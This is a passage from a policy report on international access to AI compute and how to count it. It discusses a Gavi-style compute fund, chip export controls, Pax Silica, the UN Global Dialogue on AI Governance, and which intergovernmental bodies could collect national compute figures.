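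Chips differ from vaccines in ways that would make the alliance more expensive. Once a vaccine factory is running, another dose costs little, so its owner can sell cheaply to poor countries without losing sales to rich ones. But a cloud company that rents out a scarce chip cheaply loses the higher price that an AI developer would have paid. Gavi also has bargaining power because it buys for a large share of the world's children, while a buyer with less than 1% of the world's compute would have very little.

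When vaccines were scarce during the Covid-19 pandemic, Gavi helped to run COVAX, a scheme that aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. A compute alliance that entered the market during a shortage could also find that other buyers had already taken most of the supply.

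A vaccination can also protect a child for years, while a country that receives chips needs new ones within a few years. Donors would have to replace the chips regularly or accept that the benefit is temporary.

### What else would countries need?

Delivering chips to a country still requires permission from the government that controls their export. The American rules of November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, and they could apply to donated servers as well as purchased ones. A fund can avoid some of these restrictions by renting chips where they already are, but the owner's government could later cut off some of the fund's users.

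Long contracts are risky because prices can fall or rise. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, the same work will cost about a third as much on a new chip after four years, and a buyer on a five-year fixed-price contract will be paying nearly three times as much as it would on the new chip. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and a fixed price would have protected the buyer from that increase. For their expansion phase, the gigafactories cannot charge more per unit of performance than in their original bids. This protects governments from price rises but does not guarantee them the benefit of better chips.

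Electricity and experienced staff may be harder to find than money. A large gigafactory needs 150 megawatts after expansion, and few small countries could add that much to their grids quickly. EuroHPC's briefing also proposed requiring bidders to have built and operated an AI facility of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years. This is a sensible way to avoid failed projects, but many countries without much compute have no company that would qualify. If a fund gave these countries only chips, the chips might sit idle. Remote access avoids this problem at first, but it doesn't train local operators.

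Many users need a model that someone else runs for them more than they need chips. Nick Corvino's estimate for China suggests that about 1,000 H100-equivalents could serve hundreds of millions of casual chatbot users, so a small country could provide a basic service with very few chips. Paying for an existing service would be simpler still, and the country would get improvements to the model without buying new hardware. EuroHPC followed the same reasoning when it decided to take up to half of its first machine time as finished services.

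Hardware matters more to a university that wants to train models, or to a ministry that can't send its records to a foreign company. AI agents also use far more compute than casual chat, so a country that relies on them heavily may outgrow a small cluster. A fund could ask applicants what work they want to do, then offer them model access, rented chips or their own machine based on their needs. A health ministry that needs a translation tool would then not have to compete for GPUs with a laboratory building a model for a local language.

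## Which governments and forums could agree on this?

A fund for compute or a joint count of it would need many governments to accept the same terms. So far they have mostly acted alone. The United States licenses chip exports, the EU pays towards gigafactories, India subsidises GPU rental and China publishes a national compute total. The joint statements of 2026 mainly cover AI in general or the supply chains behind it.

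On 19 November 2026, the day the American rule on remote access took effect, Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint declaration, whose four points cover UN reform, a promise about the supply of refined oil products, limits on the International Criminal Court, and talks on reducing nuclear risks. The leaders made no promise about chips or AI. They may have discussed both in private, since China had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule days earlier.

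The advanced economies went a little further at a summit France hosted earlier in the year. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, they made commitments on protecting children from AI and discussed AI infrastructure and supply chain security. France also brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt.

### The American coalition

The United States has put most of its effort into Pax Silica, a group it started in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, said at the Hudson Institute that one of the government's aims is to make American-led systems "the global default".

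Pax Silica grew quickly. India was not an original member but joined during its own AI summit in February 2026, as ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Britain and the EU as members as of June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the total at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

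Fewer governments have signed the more demanding texts. In June, 35 economies signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting technology and infrastructure: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports left out Singapore and counted nine. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards, according to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times report.

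The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) says the declaration sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Under the framework, sensitive technologies include goods, software, components and know-how that could give a hostile country a military advantage. Advanced AI chips fit that description. A machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), lists ports, energy systems and digital platforms as examples of critical infrastructure.

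The signatories also planned five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. None has a stated focus on measuring or sharing compute, though the supply chain group could take up measurement. Helberg said the accord would help members exchange information about parts of the supply chain that need more suppliers. Members could learn from this who depends on whom for memory or packaging, but not how many chips each country has, and the exchange would not give them a right to use each other's chips.

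A more concrete plan for sharing data is the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that the US State Department wants to start in Panama. It would combine shipping records with customs declarations and attach a cryptographic proof to each shipment, so that officials could concentrate on suspicious cargo. If it covered AI servers, customs officers at both ends of a route would work from the same record, which would help with the gaps between two countries' trade statistics that analysts now use to estimate smuggling. But Panama is far from the South-East Asian routes where investigators have found most of their evidence of chip smuggling.

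The money is also uncertain. The State Department offered up to $50 million for the system and gave applicants eight days in August, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the award. It also could not determine how much Congress had provided for a separate $250 million Pax Silica fund the department announced in March.

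Membership in Pax Silica has not protected governments from American export controls. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Commerce Department's export bureau released the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, regardless of who will use them. A government that joined to secure its chip supply might reasonably doubt the benefit. Bean reports other criticisms, including that Pax Silica is non-binding and unfocused and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

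### China's position

China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and objecting to exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of a large market, and that leading countries should provide "open, stable and predictable public goods".

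These are general positions on AI and trade, and none includes an offer to share compute or report more about it. The same article says China will not surrender control over critical technologies. China has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which is inconsistent with its objection to using supply chains as weapons.

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes both WAICO and Pax Silica as groupings that the UN cannot compete with. The United States would probably be as unwilling to report its compute to a China-led body as China would be to report its own to Pax Silica.

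China has done more than the United States to measure its compute, because its industry ministry regularly announces a national total. That total is ambiguous, but the United States has no official figure to offer.

### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

Many developing countries put getting access to compute ahead of measuring it, and they argued for this at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended.

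Organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference matters for any agreement on compute, because a government that wants machines has little interest in a register meant mainly to restrict them unless the agreement also provides some.

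In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for mandatory technology transfer and more finance for AI infrastructure, including the proposed Global Fund on AI. It also wanted countries to treat their training data as a sovereign resource and to have an equal voice in setting standards. It called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", which would be hard to deliver without figures on how much compute each recipient had before and after receiving support.

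The meeting's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary listing four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), reproduces them. Under the second, the co-chairs say that persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and other resources shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. They call sustained investment, international cooperation and access to relevant technologies essential.

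This passage doesn't commit any government to anything on compute, because the co-chairs were describing what they had observed. It contains no sum of money, deadline or unit of measurement. Developing countries can still cite it when they ask for compute, for example at the next session, in New York in May 2027.

Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the United States stayed out of the process or played only a marginal part in it, and that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments.

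### Which body could collect the figures?

Four existing groups could plausibly run a common count of AI compute. The table compares the share of the world's total that each group's members hold. It uses Epoch AI's import count, in which 72% is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere.

| Group | Members | Share of the world's AI compute | Means of collecting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy countries, without China or India | 72 to 90% | Expert group and cloud indicator |
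| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | 82 to 100% | No permanent staff, but it has set up a data system before |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | At most 28% without the United States | Voluntary submissions |
| San Francisco signatories | Ten countries, without China | 72 to 90% | Five planned working groups |

The ranges are wide because the import count does not divide the 18% among the countries in each group. Even so, much depends on the United States. If it gave no figures, a UN count that included every other country would cover barely a quarter of the total.

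The OECD has the most experience, but its definition and cloud indicator are far from providing national totals for AI compute. China is also unlikely to send confidential figures to an organisation it does not belong to.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it created the grain data system AMIS. But China's grain figures have gaps, so membership does not guarantee complete data. Several places that matter a great deal for chips, including Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, are not members.

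Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed in November 2026. Its themes include human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Chatham House had argued in August that Britain was well placed to bring middle powers together on common AI standards, because it belongs to Pax Silica and talks to both the United States and China. Britain could also use the presidency to ask members for their national compute totals. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China, which have the most compute, could block the request.

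The UN Dialogue has a mandate to exchange experience and build common approaches. ITU, which helps run its secretariat, already gathers telecommunications statistics from governments and could in principle add a question about data centres. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year. The New York session will fall about halfway through that year, but by then Guterres will have left office. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, so his successor cannot abolish it alone, but Chatham House warns that it could still lose priority.

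Companies own most of the compute, so a group of governments also needs a way to get figures from them. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, another initiative of November 2026, included companies from the start. Six governments and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, the largest single owner of AI compute, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

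### A club of allies or a body for everyone?

The case for starting with allies is mainly practical. Ten governments can agree on a form more easily than 163, and they are more willing to exchange confidential figures with countries they trust. They could also use the chip makers' sales figures to estimate an upper limit on the compute of countries outside the group.

Such a club could also include Taiwan, whose export records are some of the best evidence of where chips go. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but does not belong to the UN, the OECD or the G20. A nominally universal body could therefore lack the records it most needs. However, the San Francisco Declaration also lacks Taiwan among its ten signatories.

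The club's first problem would be missing American data, rather than China's absence. About three-quarters of the figures would have to come from the United States, where no law makes owners report how much compute they have. Until the US requires this, its allies could count their own chips but would have to take the American figure from Epoch AI.

Leaving out China would omit only a small share of the world's compute, but that compute is the main subject of the arguments over export controls and smuggling. A count run by the governments that restrict chip exports to China would look like a tool for enforcing those restrictions. Countries such as Malaysia, whose data centres have had Chinese customers, might decline to take part for that reason. China might also stop publishing the little data it does now.

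Rivals can share data when both sides gain from it, as oil producers and consumers do through JODI. It is harder to name a benefit that the United States and China would both get from revealing their compute, and the models of AI races don't clearly show that doing so would make them safer.

A universal body may therefore have to settle for a much smaller agreement. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House, this could include shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and a common way of reporting incidents. Chatham House thinks governments can agree on these even when tension is high, because they are technical. A common definition of AI compute would fit on that list, and accepting one would not oblige any country to reveal how much compute it has.

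Many governments also refuse to choose between the camps. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that many middle powers are "joining everything". The newspaper uses this as evidence against blocs, but it also suggests that Pax Silica does not stop its members from working with others. India, for example, signed the San Francisco Declaration, belongs to the G20 with China, and is building up its own supply of GPUs. Countries that belong to several groups could ask each group to adopt the same definition and reporting form. But if they passed one group's confidential data to another, they would lose the first group's trust.

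Chatham House also recommends smaller "compute coalitions", in which countries pool machines and expertise to depend less on the two leaders. Its examples are the EU's plan for AI infrastructure, an African AI factory that prices its services in local currencies, and a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Coalition members would have a practical reason to count compute, because they need to know what each contributes. The resulting figures would be reliable but cover a very small part of the world's compute.

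### Would the UN's plans make concentration worse?

Some critics think the UN is wrong to make wider access its main aim. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans contradict its own diagnosis. The scientific panel warned that a few companies and countries hold most of the inputs to AI, yet it also favours spreading AI quickly, which requires investment from many of the same companies. McNeil thinks the proposed Global Fund would add to the problem if it relied on those companies for computing time, models and training, because recipients could get more AI without gaining more control over it.

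The criticism is most convincing for gifts in kind. A company that donates time on its own cloud gains users who build their software around it and may have to pay full price when the gift runs out. A fund that received cash could choose between suppliers and require software that runs on more than one of them. It would still buy mostly American-designed chips, because there are few alternatives.

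The argument is weaker against the fund itself. A university with no GPUs does not become more independent by going without them, and access gives local developers a chance to build skills. McNeil wants the UN to redistribute control over AI infrastructure, but accepts that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to do this, and does not say which reforms it should recommend instead.

Aneja and Gupta go further and question the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. They want the Dialogue to set clear expectations for governments and leading AI companies, including mandatory disclosures. If those disclosures covered where chips are and who owns them, they would also help test McNeil's claim by showing whether a fund had raised a country's total when chips are counted by location but not when they are counted by owner.
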